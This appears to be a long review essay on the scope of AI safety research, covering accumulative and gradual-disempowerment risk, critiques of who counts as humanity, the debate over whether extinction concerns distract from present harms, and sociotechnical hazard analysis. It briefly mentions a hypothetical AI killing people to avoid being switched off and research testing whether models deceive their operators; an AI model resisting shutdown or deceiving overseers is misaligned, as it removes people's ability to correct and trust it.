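Even if AI safety means only preventing catastrophes, researchers may have to study social harms, because those harms might lead to one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible decline. Decisive risk is the risk of a sudden, enormous event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. In the standard thought experiment, people tell such a system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills them so that they can't switch it off. Accumulative risk is the risk that many smaller disruptions will weaken society over time, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

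Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect each other, to explain how this could happen. Different AI systems cause local disturbances, such as a wave of fake videos or a round of redundancies. These spread through the connections between the economy, politics and the military, and some grow as they spread. For example, a government steps up surveillance, citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken. Each disturbance leaves society less able to correct itself. Past some threshold, a shock that society would once have absorbed sets off one failure after another.

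Her illustration is set in 2040. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, plans for a basic income have fallen short, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake media have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

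An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, and points to how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic is at least as good evidence for the objection, because economies and supply chains largely recovered. Interconnection explains why a failure would spread quickly, but not why it would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe must be.

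Critics may also doubt that anyone could track so many interacting causes. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because it is realistic and shows where monitoring is needed. She proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. She gives a reason to want such monitoring but little evidence that it would work. Most financial regulators did not foresee the 2008 crisis, even though they had far better data than anyone has on AI's social effects. Kasirzadeh does not specify where the critical thresholds lie and suggests using simulations to refine the hypothesis.

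The scenario's final collapse also begins with a cyberattack on power grids, a kind of event that companies' safety frameworks already cover. The social harms make the damage worse and recovery harder. That is a good reason to study harms that weaken a society's ability to recover, such as mass unemployment and distrust of public information. It is a much weaker reason to study discrimination, which is in the background of the scenario but plays no clear part in the collapse. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications. The loss of a dialect would not make a power cut more dangerous, so safety researchers who studied social harms only as possible causes of collapse would have no reason to study it.

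### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment, which the Singapore Consensus has since taken up. A conference version is titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose all say in what institutions do, even while those institutions keep running smoothly. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a collapse.

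The argument starts from the claim that governments and companies serve people fairly well partly because they need people's cooperation. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. People can influence these institutions by voting, by choosing what to buy, and by being hard to replace. If the staff of a call centre go on strike, the company has to negotiate with them, but it no longer has to once an AI system answers the calls.

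AI then becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in more and more roles. Nobody has to want the final result, because a company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that replaced them with AI. As institutions need people less, people have less influence over them. A state that raised most of its money by taxing AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented.

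Losing influence in one part of society also makes people more likely to lose it elsewhere. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to lobby for looser rules that let them replace more people. AI could also give governments great influence over culture and behaviour, making it harder for people to organise against them. Eventually people could not win their influence back, because they would no longer control the institutions they would need to do it. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss would be global and permanent, and that it could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended. They also think no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

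If they are right, research on lost work and weakened institutions is safety research even in the narrowest sense. The problem would also differ from poverty, because a generous income for everyone who lost a job to AI would relieve their hardship but not restore the bargaining power their jobs gave them.

Critics dispute several steps in this argument, including the assumption that people who lose their jobs lose their influence. Shareholders rarely work for the companies they own, yet the companies mostly serve their interests, so people might keep control of AI by owning it. Defenders reply that owners depend on the state to protect their property. Someone who lives entirely on investments or a state pension could not make up for losing them by working, as a worker who loses her savings can. Many people also own few shares or none.

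If ownership does hold up, a small number of people will probably end up with most of the power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical blog post, includes a guess that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Whether machines or a few hundred shareholders run the country matters for research, because competition law and wealth taxes could do more to limit the shareholders' power. The difference may not matter much to someone who owns nothing.

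The same post questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned system might govern better. But whether it would govern better depends on whose intentions it follows. An AI that runs a welfare office exactly as the ministry wants may still serve claimants badly, and claimants would find it harder to persuade the ministry to change its approach if no human official dealt with their cases.

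A slow process should also give people time to object. Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh on this point in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition and include feedback that makes things worse but none that holds the slide back. People respond to what they believe is happening. If a bank's customers believe it is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and it fails. Similarly, workers who expected to lose their influence might join unions or vote for limits on AI long before they had lost it.

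The criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose scenario allows for temporary recoveries and includes citizens who resist surveillance, although their resistance only makes matters worse. It is stronger against the idea that people will lose power quietly. Some defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument compare the process to what happened to British monarchs, who kept their titles but lost nearly all their power. But Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed, and James II fled the country when William of Orange invaded.

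Jedlička expects serious conflict, and thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could disrupt society before the AI arrives. Timing would matter a great deal in such a conflict, because a strike is only a threat while the employer still needs the strikers. Engineers can't do much to find out how workers and voters are likely to react, or how soon. Labour historians and political scientists could help, and their work would then bear directly on a catastrophic risk.

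### Who counts as humanity

These arguments mostly assume that people agree about what counts as harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that safety researchers, even on their broad definition of the field, largely take for granted that an outcome is harmful and measurable. Work that challenges those assumptions often belongs to other fields. Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* is partly such a challenge, because they argue that "humanity" in safety research stands for only some people.

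Silva and Oduro take the argument from the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter. According to Wynter, modern Western thinkers treated one kind of person, the white, bourgeois man, as the human being in general. She calls this figure Man. Europeans defined Black and Indigenous peoples as less than human by comparison, and used that definition to justify slavery and colonial rule. Silva and Oduro think the AI safety field sets its scope in the same way, by treating one group's well-being as everyone's. In their view, harm that threatens Man counts as a catastrophe, while harm to Black people counts as bias, a lesser matter for another field.

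The natural reply is that preventing extinction protects everyone, including Black people. That is true of extinction, but existential risk also includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and somebody has to decide what that potential is. Considering only humanity as a whole also means that the destruction of an entire people would not be an existential catastrophe if the rest of humanity went on to thrive. Silva and Oduro are therefore right that harms to one group don't qualify, however terrible they are. A defender can reasonably say that "existential" describes a type of event, not how much it matters, but then it is hard to see why "safety" should apply only to events of that type.

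Silva and Oduro derived three predictions from Wynter's argument and said which results would count against them. They expected research on race to stay out of the conferences where safety research appears, safety researchers to rely more on tests of models than on evidence from people or from systems in use, and papers to describe racial harm as bias instead of as a safety problem. All three predictions held in the counts described earlier. But people who reject Wynter's argument could have predicted the same results. If researchers who study discrimination send their papers to ethics conferences because the reviewers there know the subject, papers on race will be concentrated there whatever anyone believes about humanity. A better test would be to have funders or reviewers rate pairs of proposals that address equally severe harms, only one of which falls mainly on Black people.

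Silva and Oduro also draw on a historical claim by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who in 2024 traced much of the AI safety movement to overlapping ideologies they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies continue the tradition of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children, and that they inherited its ideas about IQ and intelligence. They also see a religious pattern of paradise and apocalypse, in which the fear that AI could destroy humanity becomes a reason to build it first. Silva and Oduro conclude that the field does not leave out anti-Black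 racism by accident.

Even if this history is accurate, it can't show that the field's claims about AI are false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were committed eugenicists, and researchers who study racial discrimination routinely use correlations. Researchers need experiments to find out whether an AI system will deceive its operators, regardless of who first raised the question. The worry about machines is also older than the movement. Kasirzadeh finds it in the writing of Samuel Butler in 1863, twenty years before Galton coined "eugenics", and in Alan Turing's work in 1950.

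The origins of a belief matter more when there is little evidence for or against it. Estimates of the chance of extinction, and views about which futures are worth having, rest heavily on intuition, and members of a close community can pick up intuitions from each other without testing them. If a belief would have spread through a group whether or not it was true, the group's agreement is not evidence for it. This is a good reason to ask how a researcher defines intelligence, or whose lives a forecast includes, though the answers may be sound.

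A movement's history is also a poor guide to what its current members think. An engineer who looks for errors in training data, for example, may never have heard of Extropianism. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against assuming that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism, and against attributing bad motives to the field's founders.

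## Does concern about catastrophe take attention from present harms?

Many critics of AI safety think talk of human extinction draws attention and money away from people AI is already harming. Experiments on the American and British public mostly don't support this, and philanthropists have pledged new money to address both kinds of harm. There is much less evidence about companies and legislators, who are more likely to have to choose between the two.

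### The distraction argument

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. Also in 2023, an article in The Conversation said that a narrow focus on alignment "ignores too many pressing and potential harms", and called for more attention to exploitative labour practices, misappropriated data and ecological damage.

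The complaint that fear of catastrophe distracts from present harms returned in autumn 2026, after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that constant focus on the end of the world "has made the situation worse" (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026). The science writer Philip Ball made the same complaint in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). Mills reported in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (2026) that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, said much the same in November.

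The argument needs four premises:

1. Attention, money and political will are limited.
2. Catastrophic risk is taking a growing share of them.
3. That share would otherwise go to present harms.
4. The exchange is unjust or wasteful.

Roytburg and Miller call the injustice "deferred justice", because marginalised people must wait for fair treatment until someone has dealt with a speculative future risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar criticism on behalf of poorer countries, where disinformation campaigns had done damage before chatbots existed. It questions whether existential risk should come first when wealthy countries set the priorities.

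Spending on present harms need not fall when the share of a budget for catastrophe grows. If the share for present harms drops from 70% to 50%, spending on them falls only if the whole budget grows by less than 40%. In general, if the share for catastrophe rises from *s*₀ to *s*₁, spending on present harms stays the same when the budget grows by a factor of (1 − *s*₀) / (1 − *s*₁).

The argument that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms is strongest where time or money is fixed. If a parliamentary committee has one afternoon for a hearing on AI, an hour spent on extinction leaves less time for everything else. But a donor who becomes alarmed about AI can give more, and may also learn about other harms. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats cases like the donor's as the normal ones.

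### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

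Three groups of participants read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms, and a third only about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of each within ten years, and the impact it would have.

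The extinction headlines did affect people. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The distraction argument predicts that they would also lower the ratings of immediate harms, which mostly did not happen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of extinction headlines, earlier study | Effect in Study 3 |
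|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (Study 1, adjusted *p* < 0.01) | +0.12 (adjusted *p* = 0.22) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 (Study 2, adjusted *p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (adjusted *p* = 0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 (Study 2, adjusted *p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (adjusted *p* = 0.67) |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will look significant by chance, and the adjusted *p*-values account for this. The only sign of distraction is the fall in perceived impact in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold. It did not recur in Study 3, whose figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. If the headlines lowered the rating in that larger sample, they probably did so by no more than 0.2 points out of ten.

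This is good evidence about what people think just after reading a few headlines, but it can't show the effect of reading such headlines for years. The rating scale also doesn't make participants choose between concerns, since they can give both extinction and job losses nine out of ten. The first two studies also collected rankings by impact, which are closer to a choice, but the article's test of the distraction hypothesis relies on the separate ratings.

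In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes made a more cautious claim than the article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result does not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. A minister could read about extinction risks and remain just as worried about biased welfare software, but still give the only vacant post to a biosecurity expert.

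Warnings about extinction may also draw little public attention away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that such warnings have not produced lasting mobilisation. They say concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

### News coverage and expert opinion

Little of the news coverage of AI's risks was about extinction in the period researchers have studied. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the risks in an international sample of news coverage into six groups. Societal risks received the most coverage, followed by legal and rights-related, cognitive and content-safety risks. Existential risks were fifth, ahead of environmental ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news articles on AI risk gave more prominence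 to misinformation and malicious use than academic papers did.

Both studies came out well before the burst of coverage in autumn 2026, so we can't use them to judge whether Mollick is right about it. Hoes and Gilardi also cite research on British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. Extinction could therefore be a small part of all coverage but a large part of the coverage that frightens people.

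Experts' concerns about AI are spread across many risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who had to pick the three areas of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of experts, followed by centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If the experts had picked at random, each area would have received 12.5%, so no single fear dominated. The five-year horizon probably favoured present harms, because someone who expected a catastrophe in 2040 had no reason to pick it.

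### Where the money goes

Philanthropic spending on AI safety is growing fast. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, and its estimates add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. These totals are rough because they count some money twice and lack 2025 figures for a few funders. The missing figures make the growth look larger than it is.

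The largest new pledge to address present harms is much smaller, at $500 million. In October 2025, ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, which the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes as a five-year initiative covering democracy, education, culture, work and security. The research institute Data & Society (2026) dates the first pooled grants to May 2026.

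According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, Humanity AI gave ten organisations $500,000 each. They include the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, two of the best-known critics of the industry. Another $3 million went to a programme led by Data & Society that brings people together in libraries to discuss how communities can direct the use of AI. Humanity AI also set aside $10 million for an open call.

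Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, so the 2026 estimate for the AI safety funders is about eighteen times as large. But this compares 13 funders with a single initiative, and it leaves out the foundations' other grants, government research money and Anthropic's $200 million fund for work on AI's economic effects. Without a full total for present harms, nobody can say what share of the funding goes to catastrophic risk or how fast that share is rising.

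It is even harder to show that the safety money would otherwise have gone to present harms from AI. Coefficient Giving has about a dozen cause areas and, according to Manifund, donates its stakes in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. If it lost interest in AI safety, the money might well go to preventing malaria.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor, exists mainly to reduce catastrophic risks. According to *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*, 86% of its 2025 money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. The special rounds it added in 2026 were for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. For donors like these, a grant on deceptive AI probably competes with other causes they support, and seldom with a project on biased hiring.

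A trade-off is more plausible at the OpenAI Foundation. Manifund puts the foundation's AI safety grants for 2026 at roughly $250 million, excluding its giving to other causes such as medical research. The foundation's programme on resilience to AI covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of models, and AI's effects on young people, so a grant for one of these leaves less for the others. The foundation also plans a separate programme on economic effects. Its future spending could show whether work on catastrophe and work on present harms compete inside one organisation, but it hasn't yet published a list of its resilience grants.

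### Companies and legislators

There are no good public data on whether companies have moved staff from present harms to catastrophic risks. To find out, one would need yearly counts of each company's staff working on bias, content moderation, alignment and dangerous capabilities. If a company dismisses its ethics team while its alignment team grows, it may have transferred the posts, or it may have cut the ethics team in general layoffs and hired alignment researchers with new money.

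The closest available evidence comes from publications, and it is mixed. Strauss and colleagues found that company researchers were giving less attention to bias, as would be expected if concern about catastrophe distracted from present harms. But across the major conferences, the share of papers on ethics stayed fairly stable while the number of safety papers multiplied.

Policymakers have dealt with both present and catastrophic harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which addressed bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement when the risk of extinction was much in the news.

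These examples show that concern about extinction did not stop action on present harms, but they are now dated. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and California has since adopted rules on catastrophic risk. A list of laws is also little evidence of how much time went into them or which bills nobody drafted. Britain's decision to leave bias out of its AI institute's work is the clearest case so far of a government narrowing its focus, but the reason it gave was security, which covers more than extinction.

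### How well the argument stands up

Swoboda and colleagues have made the most careful philosophical assessment of the distraction argument. They reconstruct it from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews, in which critics say that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
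- It helps companies steer discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

For each effect they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. The success of ChatGPT, for instance, is a simpler explanation for both the worry and the growth of investment in generative AI, which rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. They also argue that executives were prominent because of the money and power they already had, and that industries such as tobacco have usually played down the dangers of their products.

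They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias and toxicity from training data might be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but useless for preventing the catastrophic failures that worry others.

The seven researchers' version of the argument is easier to defeat than the simplest one because it leaves out the premise that attention is scarce. They mention scarcity only to reply that attention is "not always zero-sum". But a committee with one afternoon for a hearing faces a trade-off even if no executive gains from it. Much of their evidence that interest in present harms has held up comes from a single 2023 analysis of search trends and grants, which can't show how much interest there would have been without the talk of extinction. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life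 Institute, which has a stake in the answer, although readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

They are more convincing on the claim that talk of extinction serves the companies. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, used the distraction argument when he said that current problems deserved full attention and that predictions about future AI were speculative. A company facing rules on its largest models has an obvious reason to prefer that view, just as a company accused of discrimination has a reason to talk about superintelligence.

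Critics can object to how funding is divided without showing that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms. If present harms receive too little money, that is unjust whether or not the money was diverted from them. This objection is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on what Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded, but it does require an argument about how much each kind of harm matters.

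### The mirror image

Some people who fear a catastrophe make the opposite complaint, that disputes over bias and misinformation distract from a danger to everyone. Tegmark's remark that other issues stop mattering once we are all extinct suggests a similar view. *Big bang, low bar* objects that critics such as *Nature*'s editors want to set existential risk aside or treat it as a problem for the distant future.

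The opposite claim, that concern about present harms takes attention from catastrophe, depends on equivalent premises and has no better evidence. Governor Newsom's veto of a bill on catastrophic risk is ambiguous. He signed bills on present harms, and he argued that the vetoed bill's focus on the largest models overlooked risks from smaller, specialised ones. But he also worried about burdening California's AI companies, and he might have vetoed the bill for that reason even if present harms had not concerned him.

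Hoes and Gilardi's design could also test whether attention to present harms reduces concern about catastrophe, because one group read only about immediate harms, but their article reports only whether attention to catastrophe reduces concern about present harms. Message testing by Trippenbach and colleagues suggests that talking about present harms may help campaigners against catastrophe by interesting people who are not moved by talk of extinction.

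### Dropping the division

Both complaints assume that AI's harms fall into two separate groups. Prunkl, who later coauthored the assessment by Swoboda and colleagues, argued in a 2020 paper with Whittlestone that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several separate questions. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) questions the division for a different reason, arguing, as Kasirzadeh later did, that the harms of existing systems can add to existential risk. If so, a project that protects public information from fakes could reduce both kinds of harm, and a funder would not need to assign it to one group.

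The overlap removes only some of the competition. If a company has one team and one week before a release, it still has to choose between testing whether the model gives women worse salary advice and testing whether it deceives its operators.

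## What does a sociotechnical approach do differently?

Researchers who take a sociotechnical approach study the model along with who will use its answers, what they will do with them, and who can step in when something goes wrong. Tests for biased salary advice or for deception cover only the model. Biased salary advice does much more damage if an employer uses it to set starting pay than if a manager treats it as one opinion among several.

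The best-known argument for the approach is a short article in the journal *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. They wrote it as AI companies were cutting teams that dealt with harm from existing systems, and Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson call the prevailing technical safety agenda "inadequate" and conclude that only a sociotechnical approach "can truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI". Curtis and colleagues later built the same idea into their research agenda.

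Lazar and Nelson's claim that technical work alone can't make AI safe is hard to dispute, because someone has to adopt a safety measure before it protects anyone. But if every adopted measure counts as sociotechnical, no evidence could prove the claim false. A fair test would compare results across organisations. Suppose fifty organisations use the same model, and its developer halves the rate of wrong answers. If harm fell by about half in all fifty, however they trained their staff and handled complaints, studying the organisations would add little, and Lazar and Nelson would be wrong. If harm fell sharply in some and stayed the same in others, Lazar and Nelson would be right about that kind of harm.

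The word "only" is hard to defend. A developer who removes a model's ability to undress people in photographs prevents that abuse of the model everywhere, without knowing anything about the schools where it might have happened. Lazar made a more modest claim at a Stanford workshop in November 2023. He said the best hope was to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power, according to *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024).

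At the workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT presented an argument from technical safety research for paying attention to people whom designers leave out. It uses a proof he developed with Simon Zhuang. Suppose someone cares about several independent things but can get her system to optimise only some of them. Under mild assumptions, if the system optimises for long enough, the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad by her own standards, because the system sacrifices the things it ignores to get more of the others.

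Hadfield-Menell then lets each *x* stand for a different person's concern. The mathematics stays the same, and the people whose concerns the system ignores miss out on the benefits and end up worse off than before. For example, a welfare office might use a system that schedules work to close as many claims as possible. The system would shift staff hours to simple claims, and disabled people with complicated ones would wait longer than they used to.

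Some workshop participants replied that the conclusion may not hold if the concerns aren't independent. For example, a clearer form would speed up both simple and complicated claims, so disabled claimants could benefit even if the system ignored them. The proof shows that exclusion can do active harm, but not how often it does.

### Five abstraction traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) explains how researchers who care about fairness can still miss its social side. Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a black box, defined only by its inputs and outputs. This abstraction lets them use one method for loans, court cases and job applications. But Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of hiring or criminal justice as a whole, so nobody can establish it by examining the software alone. They describe five traps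 that result from judging software in isolation. They were writing about systems that classify or score people, but language models have the same problems.

The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system in which fairness matters. A tool that scores defendants might come with a guarantee that racial disparities will stay below a certain level if courts use its thresholds, but the guarantee may no longer hold if judges follow the scores only in some cases. Similarly, a language model that screens CVs might recommend half the men and half the women for interview. If managers accept every recommended man but turn down one in five of the recommended women, 50% of the men and 40% of the women get interviews.

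Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a solution to a setting it doesn't suit. A chatbot that tells everyone with a persistent cough to see a doctor gives good advice where doctors are free and nearby. It is little help to someone who lives a day's journey from a clinic and needs to know which symptoms justify the trip. Selbst and colleagues point out that technical methods for adapting a model to new settings treat context as only a shift in the statistics of the data.

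In the formalism trap, people mistake a formula for the full meaning of a concept such as fairness. ProPublica considered the pretrial software it investigated unfair because the software's error rates differed between racial groups. The company that made the software considered it fair because it was equally accurate for each group. Mathematics can't settle which measure matters more. Fairness can also depend on procedure. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. A developer could fall into this trap by scoring a chatbot's fairness by how rarely it repeats stereotypes about Muslims. A model that refused to discuss Muslims at all would get a perfect score but couldn't help a Muslim student with a question about the history of her religion.

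A new tool also changes how the people around it behave, and failing to account for this is called the ripple effect trap. If employers screen cover letters with a language model, applicants will start writing theirs with one. Once every letter looks equally good, employers may go back to hiring people they know, which hurts applicants without connections. Andrus and colleagues think AI safety research considers ripple effects, but in a narrowly formal way.

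Solutionism is the belief that technology alone can solve a social or political problem. For example, a city might give its tenants a chatbot that writes good complaints about mould. If the city has only two housing inspectors, the complaints will pile up, and hiring a third inspector would help more than improving the chatbot. Andrus and colleagues recommend considering the traps in reverse order, starting with whether a technical solution is worth designing at all. The city would then have discovered its shortage of inspectors before paying for software.

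### Safety as a property of the whole system

Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* notes that safety engineering has long used sociotechnical methods. One branch, system safety, deals with accidents in systems that software partly controls, such as aircraft. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the discipline, argues that accidents happen when the people, organisations and machines in a system fail to keep it within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works as designed.

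In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology used Leveson's ideas to criticise the first *International AI Safety Report*, published a week earlier. The report's glossary defined a system as one or more models combined with components such as user interfaces and content filters, and safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe objected that the definition of a system leaves out the people who use it. Anyone who relied on that definition would look for solutions in the model or the filter and might never consider training staff, changing a procedure or banning a particular use.

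Dobbe's central point is that reliability and safety are different. A reliable component does its job consistently, but whether the result is safe depends on the context in which it is used. If a government persecutes a minority, a more accurate facial recognition system is more dangerous because it identifies members of that minority more accurately. Weather forecasts for pilots, on the other hand, are often wrong, yet flying is safe because crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe's earlier chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example from policing. Engineers can remove bias from a model that predicts crime, but officers who use their discretion in biased ways will still make more arrests in neighbourhoods that are already over-policed.

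Dobbe also disputes the idea that harm from malfunctions is "unintended". The user may not intend it and can't be expected to spot a faulty answer. But once developers know how a model malfunctions, they can foresee the harm. Dobbe thinks that they and the organisations using the model should be responsible for preventing it. Otherwise, the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

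Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, since nobody can judge safety without knowing the use. This goes a little too far, because mains electricity is about as general-purpose as a technology can be, and rules for wiring, fuses and each kind of appliance make it reasonably safe. Those rules still support Dobbe's main argument, because they apply where people use the electricity as well as at the power station.

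### A hazard analysis of a welfare chatbot

Leveson's method for finding hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Suppose a welfare ministry plans to put a chatbot on its website to tell people which benefits they can claim.

The analysts begin with losses, the outcomes everyone wants to avoid. For example, people might go without money they are entitled to, or receive money by mistake and fall into debt when they have to repay it. The analysts then look for hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that someone who qualifies for a benefit might come to believe she doesn't. The analysts turn each hazard into a requirement, in this case that nobody should give up a valid claim because of the chatbot's advice.

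Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back, with the model as one component. The ministry sets the rules and hires a supplier, the supplier configures the chatbot, and the chatbot advises claimants. Claimants decide whether to apply, and caseworkers decide whether to pay. Information flows back through conversation logs, complaints and appeals.

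In the third step, the analysts take each instruction or decision in the diagram and ask how it could cause a hazard. There are four possibilities:

- Nobody gives the instruction when it is needed, as when the chatbot doesn't tell a woman caring for her father that she can claim a carer's benefit.
- Someone gives it when it does harm. The chatbot might advise a man to claim a new benefit that automatically ends an older, more generous one.
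- It comes at the wrong time, such as after the deadline for a bereavement payment.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long. For example, the conversation ends before the chatbot mentions a compulsory medical form.

STPA calls these unsafe control actions. People can take them too, as when a caseworker rejects a claim without reading the medical evidence.

Finally, the analysts work out loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen or why a correct one might fail. Suppose the carer never applies. There could be several reasons, and retraining the model would deal with only some of them:

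| What went wrong | Would retraining help? | Another solution |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread a complicated rule | Yes | Send questions about that rule to staff |
| She gave last week's pay, although her hours vary | Partly, if the chatbot learns to ask | Have a caseworker check her earnings |
| The ministry raised the income limit, but nobody updated the chatbot's documents | No, the next change would cause the same problem | Make a named official update the chatbot before any new rule takes effect |
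| The chatbot rightly told her to phone the office, which had cut its phone staff to save money | No | Keep enough staff on the phones |
| Earlier claimants gave up in the same way without complaining, so the ministry thought the chatbot was working | No | Phone a random sample of people who used the chatbot but didn't apply |

The ministry could also promise not to reclaim money from anyone who followed the chatbot's advice in good faith. The chatbot would make just as many mistakes, but claimants would no longer fall into debt because of them, and the ministry would have a reason to find the mistakes quickly.

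A less accurate chatbot can therefore be part of a safer service. Suppose 100,000 people ask for advice. A chatbot that is right 98% of the time gives 2,000 wrong answers. One that is right 90% of the time gives 10,000 wrong answers, but if staff catch nine in ten of them before anyone loses money, 1,000 people are harmed.

STPA's results depend on which losses the analysts choose. If the ministry counted only payments to people who don't qualify as a loss, the same four steps could produce a chatbot that discourages claims. The method also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so the ministry would still have to decide which problems to address first.

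### What alignment papers count as social

In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed how research on language processing handles the social side of alignment. They searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of papers in the field, for work published between 2022 and August 2025. Keywords narrowed about 34,000 abstracts to 1,089, and automatic filtering left 790. Three annotators then read the titles and abstracts and identified the 281 papers in the review.

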